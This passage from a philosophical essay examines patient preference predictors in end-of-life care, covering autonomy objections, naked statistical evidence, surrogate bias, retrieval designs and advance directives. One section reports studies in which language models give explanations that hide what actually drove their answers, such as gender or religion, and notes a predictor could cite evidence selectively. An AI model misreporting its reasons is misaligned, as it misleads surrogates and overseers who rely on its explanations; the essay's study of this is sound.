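The case is harder when the patient has objected to a particular input. In one example, a car accident leaves Tilquin unconscious, and her surrogate, Suarez, must choose between aggressive treatment in intensive care and supportive care until she dies. Neither is clearly better medically, and Suarez is unsure which she would want. He knows she was not proud of where she was born and did not want anyone to consider it when making decisions for her. A technician tells him that the PPP's answer has a 75% chance of matching what she would want if they enter her birthplace, and a 55% chance if they leave it out.

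With two options, 55% is little better than tossing a coin. If 100 patients were in Tilquin's position, leaving out their birthplaces would give 20 more of them the wrong treatment, and for some that would be fatal. Suarez can't avoid the problem by checking whether her birthplace makes a difference in her case, because he would have to enter it to find out.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler say that Suarez should give the technician the birthplace if his only goal is to promote Tilquin's autonomy. They accept that this would go against her wish and that he faces a real dilemma. But they describe it as a conflict between her autonomy and her wishes about how he decides, and they think autonomy is usually more important. John would presumably describe it as a conflict between two parts of her autonomy. Although both sides agree that Suarez loses something either way, the choice of description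 affects how much weight the wish gets, since doctors are used to giving way to claims of autonomy and to balancing ordinary wishes against other things.

John has the stronger argument here, at least for Tilquin. While she had capacity, she decided how others should use a fact about her when deciding what to do with her body, and that is plausibly hers to decide. Overriding her would set aside an exercise of sovereignty. The authors argued that an incapacitated patient has no decision for a predictor to interfere with, but Tilquin had already made one. They seem to allow for something similar in a footnote, which says that patients with strong views about particular predictors could leave instructions (though few people make any plans of this kind). Jane's case is different because she left no instruction about her age and may never have had a view.

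Suarez may still be right to enter the birthplace. Tilquin was probably thinking of people who would look down on her, and may never have imagined that her request could make a correct decision so much less likely. If entering it raised the chance of a correct decision only from 74% to 75%, he should do as she asked. But entering it raises the chance by 20 percentage points, and her life is at stake, so the case for entering it is strong unless she knew roughly how much her request might lower that chance.

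### A present and a game show

The paper also responds to intuitions like John's with an imaginary game show. Your spouse hears a series of difficult medical scenarios and has to guess which treatment you would prefer in each. In one, you have moderate Alzheimer's disease and need a breathing tube for a while to survive pneumonia. You win a million dollars if she gets them all right and nothing otherwise. The paper assumes that the vast majority of people would want her to use the most accurate method, even if it relied on facts they would not themselves count as reasons.

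Contestants on a game show that pays only for correct answers have no reason to care about anything except accuracy. The example of John's birthday present is biased the other way, because a present is partly a sign of attention. A son who lets Alexa choose it has given his father less, even if it is exactly what his father wanted. Medical treatment is like the game show in that a ventilator has the same effect on Ruth's lungs whoever chose it. But for patients who want a particular person to think about them, treatment is also like the present. Surveys would be needed to find out how many patients feel this way and how much accuracy they would give up for it.

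### Wishes about how others decide

John judges a fact by whether it belongs to the patient's understanding of herself. In a commentary on Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler's article, O'Neil questioned their answers to John and to the objection about statistical evidence, but granted that it is not obvious what could be wrong with a predictor that improved accuracy. According to Earp and colleagues, O'Neil holds that a prediction should rest on information that the person would consider appropriately related to how her preferences were shaped, or would at least not reject as inappropriate.

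The last clause makes this standard much easier to satisfy. A remark the patient once made to her surrogate passes. Jane's age probably passes too, because she could accept that being old affects what people want without thinking of it as a reason. Tilquin's birthplace fails. A standard that separates Jane from Tilquin seems better than John's, since Tilquin could make her complaint herself, while a philosopher would have to make Jane's for her. It also gives a workable presumption in favor of including a fact unless there is some sign that the patient would object to its use.

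Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, makes the patient's objections central. People have preferences about how others predict or decide their treatment, and these may concern much more than which facts a predictor uses. Mainz calls these process preferences second-order, though they are not second-order desires in Frankfurt's sense, because they are not about the person's own desires. Mainz argues that without evidence of how strong each preference is, there is no principled reason to put someone's treatment preference ahead of their process preference.

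In one example, Adam has a severe brain haemorrhage. He has not spoken to his mother for years and feels very strongly that she should have no say if he loses capacity. She is convinced that he would not want to stay on life support, while all his other relatives are convinced that he would. His mother is right, but he never told anyone or signed a directive. If the doctors respect his preference about who decides and ignore her, the other relatives will keep him on life support against his wishes.

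Mainz's example shows that the two kinds of preference can conflict, but not that a predictor causes the conflict. Adam objects to his mother's involvement, not to software, so if a PPP correctly predicted that he would refuse life support, his doctors could follow the prediction without consulting her, and both of his preferences would be met. The example would count against predictors only if Adam objected to them.

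Some people would reject such a predictor, and Mainz points out that trying to identify them could start a regress. The best way to find out whether Adam would accept a predictor may be to use one, which raises the same question about that use, and so on. Mainz doubts that people care as much about these further questions as they do about their treatment, which seems right. A doctor can also stop the regress by asking the family. Relatives who could not say what Adam thought about life support might still know that he distrusted computers.

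Mainz treats John's argument as an instance of this objection, and *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024), a review of research on predictors, similarly describes having others decide for reasons one does not endorse as a "higher-order" matter of autonomy. But the arguments apply to different people. John's covers Jane, who has no preference about whether anyone uses her age, while Mainz's covers anyone with a process preference, including Adam, whose complaint has nothing to do with categories. The objection from process preferences doesn't depend on John's second step, so criticisms of that step don't affect it. The objection also applies to relatives who try to predict what a patient wants. Mainz recommends continuing with the PPP while looking for better ways to take process preferences seriously.

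The PPP's defenders have moved some way in this direction. The original article said that a patient's opposition to the PPP would be a reason not to use it, but not a reason of autonomy. Wendler, who answered four commentaries on that article with Wasserman in *Response to commentaries* (2023), also joined the team that proposed the P4. In 2024, that team, Earp and colleagues, proposed letting people exclude particular sources of information, such as old social media posts, or decline a P4 altogether. They described the choice of whether to use one as an instance of self-determination, which some patients might value greatly. That is close to treating Tilquin's request as a matter of autonomy.

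### The blue bus

Some people object to predictors because they dislike decisions about a particular patient being based on statistics about groups, largely regardless of which facts the predictors use. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares this with a well-known puzzle in law. A blue bus hits a car, and the court only has to decide who owned the bus. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in the city, and the Red Bus Company runs the other 1%. A somewhat reliable witness says that the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company.

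In an ordinary civil case, the injured driver needs to show only that her claim is more likely than not. Suppose the witness is right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 such accidents, 990 would involve the Blue Bus Company, and the witness would wrongly name the Red Bus Company in 198 of them. The other ten would involve the Red Bus Company, and the witness would correctly name it in eight. So when the witness names the Red Bus Company, the chance that the Blue Bus Company owned the bus is still 198 out of 206, or about 96%. Yet most American courts would not find against the Blue Bus Company, and legal scholars generally agree that this would be true even if it owned 999 buses in 1,000. They call such figures naked statistical evidence, and think a court also needs evidence about the particular accident.

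Sharadin considers two explanations of why relying on naked statistics about a person can seem wrong. The first is that it violates autonomy, because it treats an agent's conduct or preferences as if group membership determined them. The second is that nothing is wrong, and people merely hear an insult that the speaker need not intend. Suppose a dinner guest brings wine instead of beer because the host listens to National Public Radio, whose listeners tend to prefer wine. The host may bristle at the idea that she likes wine only because of what she listens to. But the guest can explain that he used a correlation to choose something she would enjoy, and she would then have little to complain about.

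Sharadin is drawn to this debunking explanation, but argues only that anyone who thinks the legal problem is serious should worry about predictors too. John accepts the explanation, so he looked elsewhere for the source of people's unease. He also doubts that such clarifications would be received as well in a life-or-death conversation as at a dinner party.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler give several reasons why the legal worry, even if sound, would not carry over to medicine. One is that the PPP would use every available predictor, not a single statistic. This helps less than it seems to, because adding a patient's sex, income and education to her age only describes a smaller group, and the evidence is still about other people. The evidence becomes individual when it includes something like her own past treatment decisions. They also note that relatives could still contribute what they know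 about the patient unless doctors were to follow the prediction even if the family objected.

Their best point is that evidence against a defendant has to defeat a presumption of innocence, or of not being liable. The PPP is for cases where nobody knows what the patient would choose and neither option is clearly better for her, so there is often no presumption to defeat, as in Ruth's case. CPR is an exception, as they acknowledge, because doctors attempt it unless they have clear reason to think the patient was against it. A hospital that withheld CPR based on a patient's age and income would be using naked statistics against a presumption, and the comparison with the bus company would then have some force.

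Courts also hold someone responsible, which a treatment decision does not. If market share alone could establish liability, the Blue Bus Company would pay for accidents however carefully its drivers drove. Predicting that Ruth would accept a ventilator does not blame her for anything, and a mistaken prediction would harm the person it was meant to help. So one can agree with the courts about the bus and still use statistics in treatment decisions. A predictor would rely most on naked statistics for patients with no relatives and no recorded wishes, but its defenders find it least objectionable for these patients because the alternative is to know even less about what they want.

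### Which facts to admit, and how to weigh them

*Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (Sharadin 2019) discusses Mr T, an 88-year-old Black man whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. He cannot speak or swallow, and has no family or friends. Without a feeding tube and an opening in his windpipe he will probably die within weeks, and with them he would still have less than six months to live. One of his doctors has read that Black patients consistently prefer more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether the doctors should conclude from this that Mr T would want these procedures.

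Sharadin assumes that doctors may sometimes use predictors and asks which facts their builders should include. He would leave out some facts that predict preferences only because they are associated with a false moral belief. Suppose victims of long-term domestic abuse were less likely to want palliative care because they had come to think that their suffering mattered less than other people's. A doctor should not decide to let them suffer on the basis of that belief. Sharadin would also leave out facts that are peripheral to who a person is, even if they predicted well. Most people would accept a prediction based on their religion, but not one based on whether they prefer American football or basketball.

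The two exclusions need different defences. With the abuse victims, the preference itself is suspect, for the same reason that Joan's wish to spare her daughter was. A perfectly accurate predictor would still predict that preference. Without the history of abuse, the model estimates what an otherwise similar person would want. That may be the better thing to estimate, but it no longer predicts what this patient would have chosen. With the sports fans, nothing is wrong with the preference. Sharadin's appeal to what is central to a person's identity is essentially John's principle, and the distinction between evidence and reasons answers it in the same way. If a taste for basketball really did show which treatment someone wanted, it would be odd to give them the wrong one because the evidence was trivial. There would be good reason to doubt that such a correlation was real, but that is a statistical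 objection.

Race is a harder case than sport. Mr T might be offended by a guess about his wishes based on his race, or he might want every available treatment because he has seen doctors give up too early on Black patients. In the second case, his race would be weak evidence of a reason he would firmly endorse. His doctors cannot ask him, and he has no relatives who could tell them which is true.

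Sharadin's next problem is how much weight each fact should get. One person might think that religion should count for three times as much as ethnicity, while another might think the opposite, and Sharadin can't see what data would settle the matter. But if the goal is accuracy, data can settle much of it, because researchers can test which weights best predict the answers of people who weren't in the sample. The choice is about values only if the weights are supposed to reflect something besides accuracy, such as how important religion is to the patient's identity. Someone who rejects John's second step has less reason to want weights of that kind.

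Because reasonable people will disagree about both questions, Sharadin expects doctors to face several reasonable predictors that give conflicting answers. He proposes giving them equal weight and treating their predictions as independent evidence. If one model gave a 70% chance that Mr T would want the procedures and another gave a 70% chance that he would not, the two would cancel out and leave his doctors at 50%, which fairly reflects their ignorance. However, models trained on the same survey are not independent. If two independent models each gave a 70% chance that he would want the procedures, doctors who started from even odds could be about 84% confident that he would. If the models were trained on the same respondents' answers, the right figure might still be close to 70%.

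### What patients say they want

Both John and his critics rely on claims about what patients want. John called the use of a predictor "disturbing" and reported that many of his friends and colleagues agreed. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler cite the largest survey they knew of, which Wendler and colleagues published in 2016. Its respondents said what they would want if a PPP made surrogates' predictions more accurate:

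| Preferred use of the predictor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Give the prediction to the family | 54% |
| Follow it unless the family objects (soft default) | 18% |
| Follow it even if the family objects (hard default) | 7% |
| Do not use it at all | 15% |

Nearly 80% of respondents wanted the prediction used in some way, so John's friends are probably unusual. But only a quarter wanted doctors to follow it, even as a default. The largest group wanted their relatives to have it, and the relatives could then consider it alongside what they know about the patient's reasons. John could be comfortable with most of this. Respondents also had to assume an improvement in accuracy that nobody had yet demonstrated in practice.

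The answers don't test John's premise directly, because the reported options concern how much authority the predictor should have, not which facts it should use. Someone who shared Tilquin's feelings about her birthplace could still have chosen any of the first three options. Researchers could test the premise by asking people to choose between a predictor that ignores their age and is right 65 times in 100 and one that uses it and is right 70 times, and then varying the gap. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they had forthcoming findings on a related question, how accurate a P4 would have to be before patients and relatives were willing to use it.

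Mainz argues that the 15% should trouble the PPP's supporters. If 15% of patients did not want life support, supporters would not let that figure alone settle everyone's default treatment, so a similar figure should not settle whether to use a predictor on everyone. The comparison is fair, but it can also support the PPP. For treatment, a supporter would look for evidence about the individual patient and, if there was none, go with what most similar people want. For process preferences, that would mean asking the family whether the patient had ever objected to such tools, and using the predictor if nobody knew of an objection. About one patient in seven would still not have wanted it, which is a good reason to ask people while they have capacity.

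Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler also use survey evidence to argue that people mostly value their family's involvement because they think relatives know what they want. In the survey evidence, 21.8% put their family's involvement first even when the family does not know what they want. They call this a small proportion, and suggest that some of these people may be unconsciously influenced by a belief that their relatives do know. But 21.8% is a substantial minority, and it would take good evidence to explain away their stated preference. In some surveys, up to one in four people wanted their doctors to decide rather than their relatives.

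### Do relatives reason as the patient would?

John's case for relatives depends on the factual claim that a well-meaning husband or sister is more likely than a predictor to think in terms the patient would endorse. He says cautiously that relatives at least try to do this, but they may fail. The accuracy studies do not show why surrogates go wrong. One possibility is that surrogates consider what they would want themselves rather than what the patient would want.

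Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, in which nearly 6,000 people each considered two imaginary patients, one with dementia and one without. Every patient was 85, depended on others for daily activities, and was now unconscious with a sudden, severe illness. The researchers randomly varied other details, including the treatment, the surrogate's relationship to the patient, and whether the patient had an advance directive.

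Respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend that the surrogate choose it. They were less likely to support it for the patients with dementia (21.5%) than for the others (39.8%). This gap of 18.3 percentage points was about the same (18.6 points) when the patient had a directive asking for life-sustaining treatment, so respondents treated dementia as a reason against treatment even when the patient had requested it in writing. The researchers suggest that respondents may have wanted to spare the patient and family pain, or may have wrongly believed that nobody with dementia can have a good quality of life.

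The respondents were not surrogates, and the patients were hypothetical strangers. When a patient had no directive, respondents knew almost nothing about what the patient valued, so relying on their own preferences may have been the best they could do. A daughter who has known her father for 50 years would know much more about his values. The scenarios also omitted how severe the dementia was and how likely the patient was to survive, and respondents may have filled in those details differently. The result for patients with directives is more worrying, because respondents knew what those patients had asked for. Still, the study is stronger evidence that people bring their own values to such decisions than that relatives cannot set their own values aside.

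Relatives often share a background, so what Peter would want for himself is some evidence of what Ruth would want, and going by it is not always a mistake. But if he relies on it, he is doing roughly what a PPP does, with his own wishes as the only data point. By John's standard, he then has no advantage over the software unless Ruth would endorse deciding by what her son would want for himself. Some parents would endorse this, but others would be appalled.

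The researchers recommend choosing a surrogate whose values match one's own and talking regularly and explicitly about the goals of care. The advice is sensible, but in the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed, surrogates were no more accurate when patients had chosen them or talked with them beforehand. Perhaps those patients chose for love or convenience rather than for shared values, and perhaps the conversations were vague. More simply, Ruth's doctor can ask Peter what he would want for himself before asking what his mother would want. If the two answers match, the doctor can ask what he knows about her that makes him think so.

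## Does training on a person's own words capture their reasons?

The P4's designers proposed it partly to answer objections like John's. In 2024, Earp and colleagues claimed that because a P4 would learn from material specific to the patient, its predictions would reflect her own reasons and values more directly than a PPP's. In 2025, Earp and colleagues added that the P4 would draw on the patient's own recorded expressions and behaviour. If they are right, a P4 could give a surrogate a closer reflection of the patient's reasons and values, even if a PPP were more accurate.

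### What a person's record contains

Suppose Ruth turned down a hip replacement three years ago. Her medical file records the refusal, which is a fact about her. That week she emailed a friend to complain about the parking at the clinic. The email is in her own words, but it doesn't explain her decision. She gave a reason only in another email, where she said she was refusing because the recovery would take all summer and she would miss her garden.

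A P4's training material could include all of these, and Earp and colleagues expect such material to contain a person's preferences "if only implicitly". But if a model learned from the bare refusal that Ruth would probably refuse other operations, it would be relying on how people who refuse one operation tend to behave. Although the refusal is personal to Ruth, the model would be using it much as a PPP would.

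### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Beatrice Marchegiani argues that a P4 fails whether or not the record contains what the surrogate needs. If the patient made a statement that bears on the decision, people can read it themselves. If she didn't, the model relies on patterns from other people's writing, though it may still sound like her. For example, it might have learned that people who order Chinese takeaways and watch horror films tend to refuse life support.

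Her example is Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. In one version, Alice had told a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than that. A P4 correctly predicts that she would refuse, but the original conversation is more useful because it shows that the remark was recent and part of a long, serious discussion. In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant, and the P4 predicts just as firmly that she would want life support.

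Marchegiani thinks the most realistic case is one in which a person's record contains conflicting views. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that taught its members that withdrawing life support was a sin, and she often repeated this teaching. Recently she confided her doubts to a friend, but kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani expects a P4 to follow the view that appears most often, and so to miss Alice's change of mind.

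Some of this depends on how developers train the model. They could include each message's date and recipient in the training text, and a model might then learn that Alice spoke differently to her friend. They could also train it more heavily on important sources, as Earp and colleagues suggest. Marchegiani replies that anyone who knows which data matter can simply read them, but a developer could know that medical questionnaires matter more than shopping lists without knowing which of 40,000 messages to read. Weighting by source still would not help with Alice, whose conflicting statements all come from private conversations.

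The problem of missing evidence is harder to fix. In 2026, Earp and colleagues called the risk that a system will fall back on the general model an addressable technical problem, because developers can control how strongly fine-tuning changes that model. That control helps when the patient's material and the general model support different answers. But if Alice never wrote anything relevant, further training on her messages can't supply the missing evidence. A reader also can't tell from the output whether the system has fallen back on the general model. According to Marchegiani, methods for tracing an output to particular training texts are either too computationally demanding or unreliable when the model paraphrases.

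### Retrieving the patient's words

Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a Patient Preference Retriever, which searches the same material but doesn't write an answer on the patient's behalf. It would work as follows:

1. A doctor enters a question, such as whether Alice would want to be kept alive with severe brain damage and very little chance of recovery.
2. The software compares the question with Alice's emails, messages and posts using vector search. This technique turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and finds those closest to the question.
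3. It shows the relevant passages word for word, each with its date, its context and a link to the original.
4. It sorts them into passages that suggest she would refuse treatment and passages that suggest she would accept it.
5. Alice's relatives and doctors judge what the passages mean and how much weight each deserves.

In a sample result, the evidence for refusing treatment includes an email from Alice to her sister about not wanting to live "hooked up to machines", and a confirmation that Alice had registered as an organ donor. The evidence for treatment includes a message to her partner about not wanting to leave her children, and an email telling a new colleague that faith was a big part of who Alice was.

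Deciding which side the organ donation and the faith belong on already takes interpretation. Many donors would want doctors to try everything first, and faith can support either choice, as it could for Jane. The retriever's sorting therefore involves some of the judgements that Marchegiani wants to leave to people. But the retriever also displays the passages, so Alice's sister can object if she thinks one is on the wrong side.

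Similarity of meaning may also be a poor guide to relevance. Ruth's messages about knitting for the baby have little in common with a question about ventilators, but they may be Peter's best evidence. *Less Is Personal* (2026) studies a related design, in which software retrieves some of a user's records and puts them in a language model's prompt without retraining the model. It proposes choosing records by how much each adds about that particular user, rather than by similarity of meaning. This might help find the knitting messages, though it would still have to work for medical decisions.

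Marchegiani accepts that a retriever threatens privacy more than a P4 does. Word-for-word passages could reveal an affair to Alice's family, or a friend's secrets to her doctors. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. Families would also have to cope with conflicting passages instead of getting one answer. Marchegiani regards this as a strength, because the conflicts are there in Alice's record.

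### Many weak signals

The best reply for the P4 is that it may combine weak evidence from many passages, even if none of them states the person's preference. Suppose Ruth never wrote about intensive care, but her messages contain ten small hints that she would put up with a hard recovery for more time with her family, such as a mention of flying to a christening with a broken wrist. Suppose also that each hint is 1.25 times as likely to come from someone who would accept the ventilator as from someone who would refuse it. Starting from even odds, one hint raises the probability of acceptance only to 56%, but ten independent hints raise it to about 90% (1.25¹⁰ is about 9.3, or odds of 9.3 to 1). A relative given a list of the passages might dismiss every one. The gain would be smaller if several hints came from the same episode, since they would not be independent.

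Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can pick up values nobody states. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 made-up agents. Each agent chose between two options of one kind, such as flats, using randomly set weights for five features, such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 choices by each agent but not the weights. When the models made new choices for the agents, the weights they used correlated with the agents' true weights at 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. But Ruth's emails are much messier than the choices of these agents, who applied their weights to five listed features with perfect consistency.

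A model can also learn how much weight to give each hint only from other people. Marchegiani would say that this turns the P4 back into a PPP. She is right that the P4 relies on patterns across people, but that isn't disrespectful in itself, for the reasons given against John's argument. Peter also uses what he knows about people in general to interpret his mother's letters. So weak signals might make a P4 accurate even when the record contains no relevant statement. But they wouldn't show that its predictions reflect the patient's reasons, because Ruth might not regard any of the ten hints as a reason to accept a ventilator.

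### Asking the model for reasons

Earp and colleagues doubt that surrogates always need the patient's reasons, since a family can respect what a patient wanted without knowing why. But in the same paper they want a P4 to discount refusals that came only from something like a morbid fear of needles. A list of past refusals would not show which ones to discount, so the system needs some evidence of why the patient refused.

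Earp and colleagues also suggest that a P4 could supply reasons. For example, it might report that on 6 June 1990 a patient emailed a friend whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, and said that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. They call this a relevant but not decisive reason, which people should weigh with everything else they know about the patient.

A language model can invent a plausible email, so the system would have to link to the original. A surrogate could then read it and ask whether the patient would still accept what he wrote as a reason. It is much harder to find out whether the email influenced the prediction.

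### Did the stated reason produce the answer?

People often misreport why they chose something, and language models do too. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials. Its explanations often cited age and personal qualities but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it still preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time.

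Matton and colleagues turned this into a general test. They had a second model change one element of a question at a time, measured how much each change affected the answers, and compared that effect with how often the explanations implied that the element mattered. On medical questions, they found explanations that misled readers about which evidence had influenced the answer.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for such hidden influences in seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In one test, they varied a sentence about religious affiliation in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications, it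 rejected one, calling the applicant's debts too serious a concern, and approved the other, saying good credit outweighed the same debts.

A P4 could similarly cite Ruth's love of her family to justify whichever treatment it had predicted. The messages it quoted might all be real, but it could leave out those that supported a different treatment. Peter could partly guard against this by asking for the best evidence for the opposite answer, which Marchegiani's retriever would provide.

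Models vary widely in how often their written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints towards a particular answer to 498 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Across 41,832 runs, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found such mentions in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers, which may be all that a surrogate reads. These rates depend partly on how mentions are measured. In related work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

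An explanation can leave something out and still be useful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical standard, that an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs, and argues that models' explanations meet it. Peter could test a P4's explanation this way. If the P4 predicts that Ruth would refuse because she couldn't bear to lose her independence, it should give a different answer when he asks about an illness she would fully recover from.

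The most encouraging results come from Plunkett and colleagues, who also asked their fine-tuned models how heavily they weighted each feature. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models used at 0.54 and 0.50. Answers from the original models, which had not been trained on the agents' choices, barely correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01). After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the agents, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest figure they knew of for people was about 0.80. They did not test whether the models were introspecting, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers this unlikely for language models' explanations generally. But for a surrogate, accurate reports matter more than introspection. The greater difficulty is that an accurate report would describe the model's weights, and nobody knows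 Ruth's true weights to compare them with.

Researchers can also test a particular explanation directly. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes asking a model for a small change to the input that would reverse its answer, and checking whether the change does so. For a P4, the natural test would be to retrain the model without the cited email and ask again. The test is much easier if the system puts retrieved records in the prompt, as in *Less Is Personal*, because someone can delete the email from the prompt. Researchers should repeat the test several times, since *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that identical inputs can give different outputs. The result could still mislead, because if three other emails say the same thing, deleting one might change nothing even though the model relied on it.

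### Does social media show what a person values?

A system can cite a person's words faithfully and still mislead if the words themselves are unreliable. Earp and colleagues' 2026 paper answers several critics who doubt that social media posts reveal a person's real values. Rahimzadeh points out that many people post only the version of their lives that they want others to see. Gligorov and Randall add that fear of judgement affects the preferences people express in public.

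Earp and colleagues reply that some people express themselves more freely online, especially if they find it hard to open up face to face. They cite research in which people who felt more able to express their "true self" on Facebook posted more often and shared more personal and emotional content. Developers might therefore be able to tell whose posts are more revealing. This is a weak basis for a medical prediction, because the research measured how people felt about their posts, and someone can feel sincere on Facebook without ever posting anything relevant to dialysis.

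Their better point is that people also present polished versions of themselves in advance care planning, where they may stress family or religion and play down their wish for freedom. Alice did the same in private messages to her family. This problem arises in every setting, because people adapt what they say to their audience.

A polished post can be as good evidence of a person's values as something less guarded. Suppose Joan posts about facing illness with courage, but at two in the morning searches for ways to avoid a hospital appointment. If she would calmly defend courage as part of a good life, on Watson's account the post is closer to her values than the search is. But she may have written it only to impress her cousins. A surrogate who can see the post, its date and who could read it might be able to tell whether it reflects her values. A model's prediction alone doesn't show whether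 the post influenced it.

### Two equally accurate systems

Suppose two systems are each right for 75 of every 100 patients like Ruth, and both report a 75% chance that she would accept the ventilator. One reports only this figure, while the other also shows Peter an email Ruth wrote two years ago to a friend whose husband had just spent five weeks on a ventilator. Ruth said she would go through all that to get back to her own house, but not to end up in a nursing home.

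On the preference-satisfaction view, neither system is better if Peter simply follows its prediction. If he applies the endorsement test, the bare figure includes no consideration for him to test. He can think of one himself, such as the great-grandchild, but he can't learn from the figure whether his mother would agree that it matters here.

In the email, Ruth gives getting home as a consideration, which favours the ventilator only if she has a reasonable chance of living in her own house again. Peter can also take into account that her lungs were better when she wrote it, and that she may have been trying to comfort her friend. He can ask the doctors how likely she is to go home. If they say one in ten, her own reason probably counts against the ventilator, even though the system predicted that she would accept it. The 75% applied only to starting treatment, but the email can also help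 him decide whether to continue if her chances get worse after three weeks.

Peter should be careful about treating the email as further support for the prediction. If the email helped produce the 75%, he would be counting it twice. If the system reached its figure without the email and found it afterwards, the email is additional evidence. So even though Peter can read the email himself, he needs to know whether the citation is faithful to judge how confident to be.

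A vivid email could also lead surrogates to overrule correct predictions. Suppose they overrule the system for 20 of the 100 patients. If it was wrong about 12 of these, they correct 12 decisions and make eight wrong, so the number of correct decisions rises from 75 to 79. But if they choose the 20 no better than at random, they correct five and make 15 wrong, and the number falls to 65.

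## Can a correct prediction take the place of a choice?

A surrogate who overrules a correct prediction gives the patient a treatment she did not want, but it is less obvious how a hospital could wrong a patient by following one. In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin imagines a patient who completed a detailed advance directive before an accident left her incapacitated. She used it to refuse extensive palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure, in exactly the circumstances she is now in. Her doctors consult the hospital's ethics board, which finds that people with her demographic characteristics have a 99.94% chance of wanting such care. The board concludes that she really wants it too, despite what she wrote, and the doctors provide it.

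Sharadin stresses that no supporter of predictors has proposed using them this way. The patient seems to have a serious complaint, but identifying it is surprisingly hard.

### The complaint against the hospital

She could complain that she is not getting the treatment she wants, but people sometimes make mistakes about their own preferences. However rare these mistakes are, Sharadin can pick a percentage high enough that the directive is more likely to be wrong than the prediction.

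A real hospital could not reach that conclusion so easily. It would presumably have got its figure by asking people what they want. If so, six in every 10,000 similar people refuse the care, the patient is one of the six, and the figure does not show whether they are mistaken about what they want. The board would need separate evidence that most people who refuse such care in writing are mistaken. If it knew that five of every six such refusals were mistakes, the patient would probably be getting the treatment she prefers, and she would need some other ground for objecting to it.

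The patient might say she wanted the doctors to follow her directive. Sharadin replies that this would be an odd thing to want for its own sake, like insisting on finishing food you dislike at a buffet with endless choices. He stipulates that her only aim in writing the directive was to get the treatment she prefers. Yet in some moods he still thinks she has a real complaint.

Sovereignty explains why the patient can complain. She made a decision that was hers to make, and the hospital replaced it. Suppose election officials notice that a lifelong supporter of one party has voted for its rival. They are almost certain that she ticked the wrong box, and they are right. If they change her ballot, they give her the vote she meant to cast, and her only aim in voting was to help her party. She can still complain because the vote was hers, whatever she hoped to achieve with it. Similarly, even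 if the patient wrote her directive purely to get a certain treatment, knowing a better way to get her that treatment does not entitle the hospital to rewrite it.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock made a similar point in *Deciding for Others*. As Funer and Hempeler quote them, directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Signing a directive, like signing a contract, changes what other people may do. Buchanan and Brock call a competent person's informed choice "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference", and give it more moral weight than indirect evidence of what the person prefers.

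Funer and Hempeler rank stated choices above inferred ones for two reasons. A stated choice is usually better evidence of what the patient would want, and the patient exercised self-determination in making it. Only the second reason applies in Sharadin's case, because he stipulates that the prediction is the better evidence. If the patient still has grounds to complain, as she seems to, the second reason matters even without the first.

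Some of what a patient said earlier is only evidence of her preferences, rather than a decision. When Alice told her friend that she could think of nothing worse than complete paralysis, she was describing how she felt. If she had told her doctor the same thing in a conversation meant to settle her future care, she would have been making a decision, even without signing anything. The difference is whether she meant to settle the question, and a model trained on both conversations could easily treat them alike.

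A directive is still weaker than a present choice, because the patient wrote it without seeing her current situation and can no longer change her mind. The board's statistic could also be useful, because if almost nobody refuses palliative care, the patient may have thought that "palliative" meant abandoning her. Her doctors should ask her relatives, or whoever helped her with the form, what she understood by it. If she misunderstood the word, she never refused the care they are offering. But if she understood it and was wrong about what would suit her, the decision was still hers to make.

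### What she would have agreed to

Ruth left no directive to override. A predictor could show at most that she would have agreed to the ventilator. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) considers two objections to giving such hypothetical consent any weight.

One objection to relying on hypothetical consent is that consent only has its effect if somebody gives it. A thirsty person gets no relief from water that would have been there under other conditions. The other objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the person's reasons for consenting. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live and cares about people and projects. Those already seem to be good reasons to give her the blood, regardless of what she would have agreed to.

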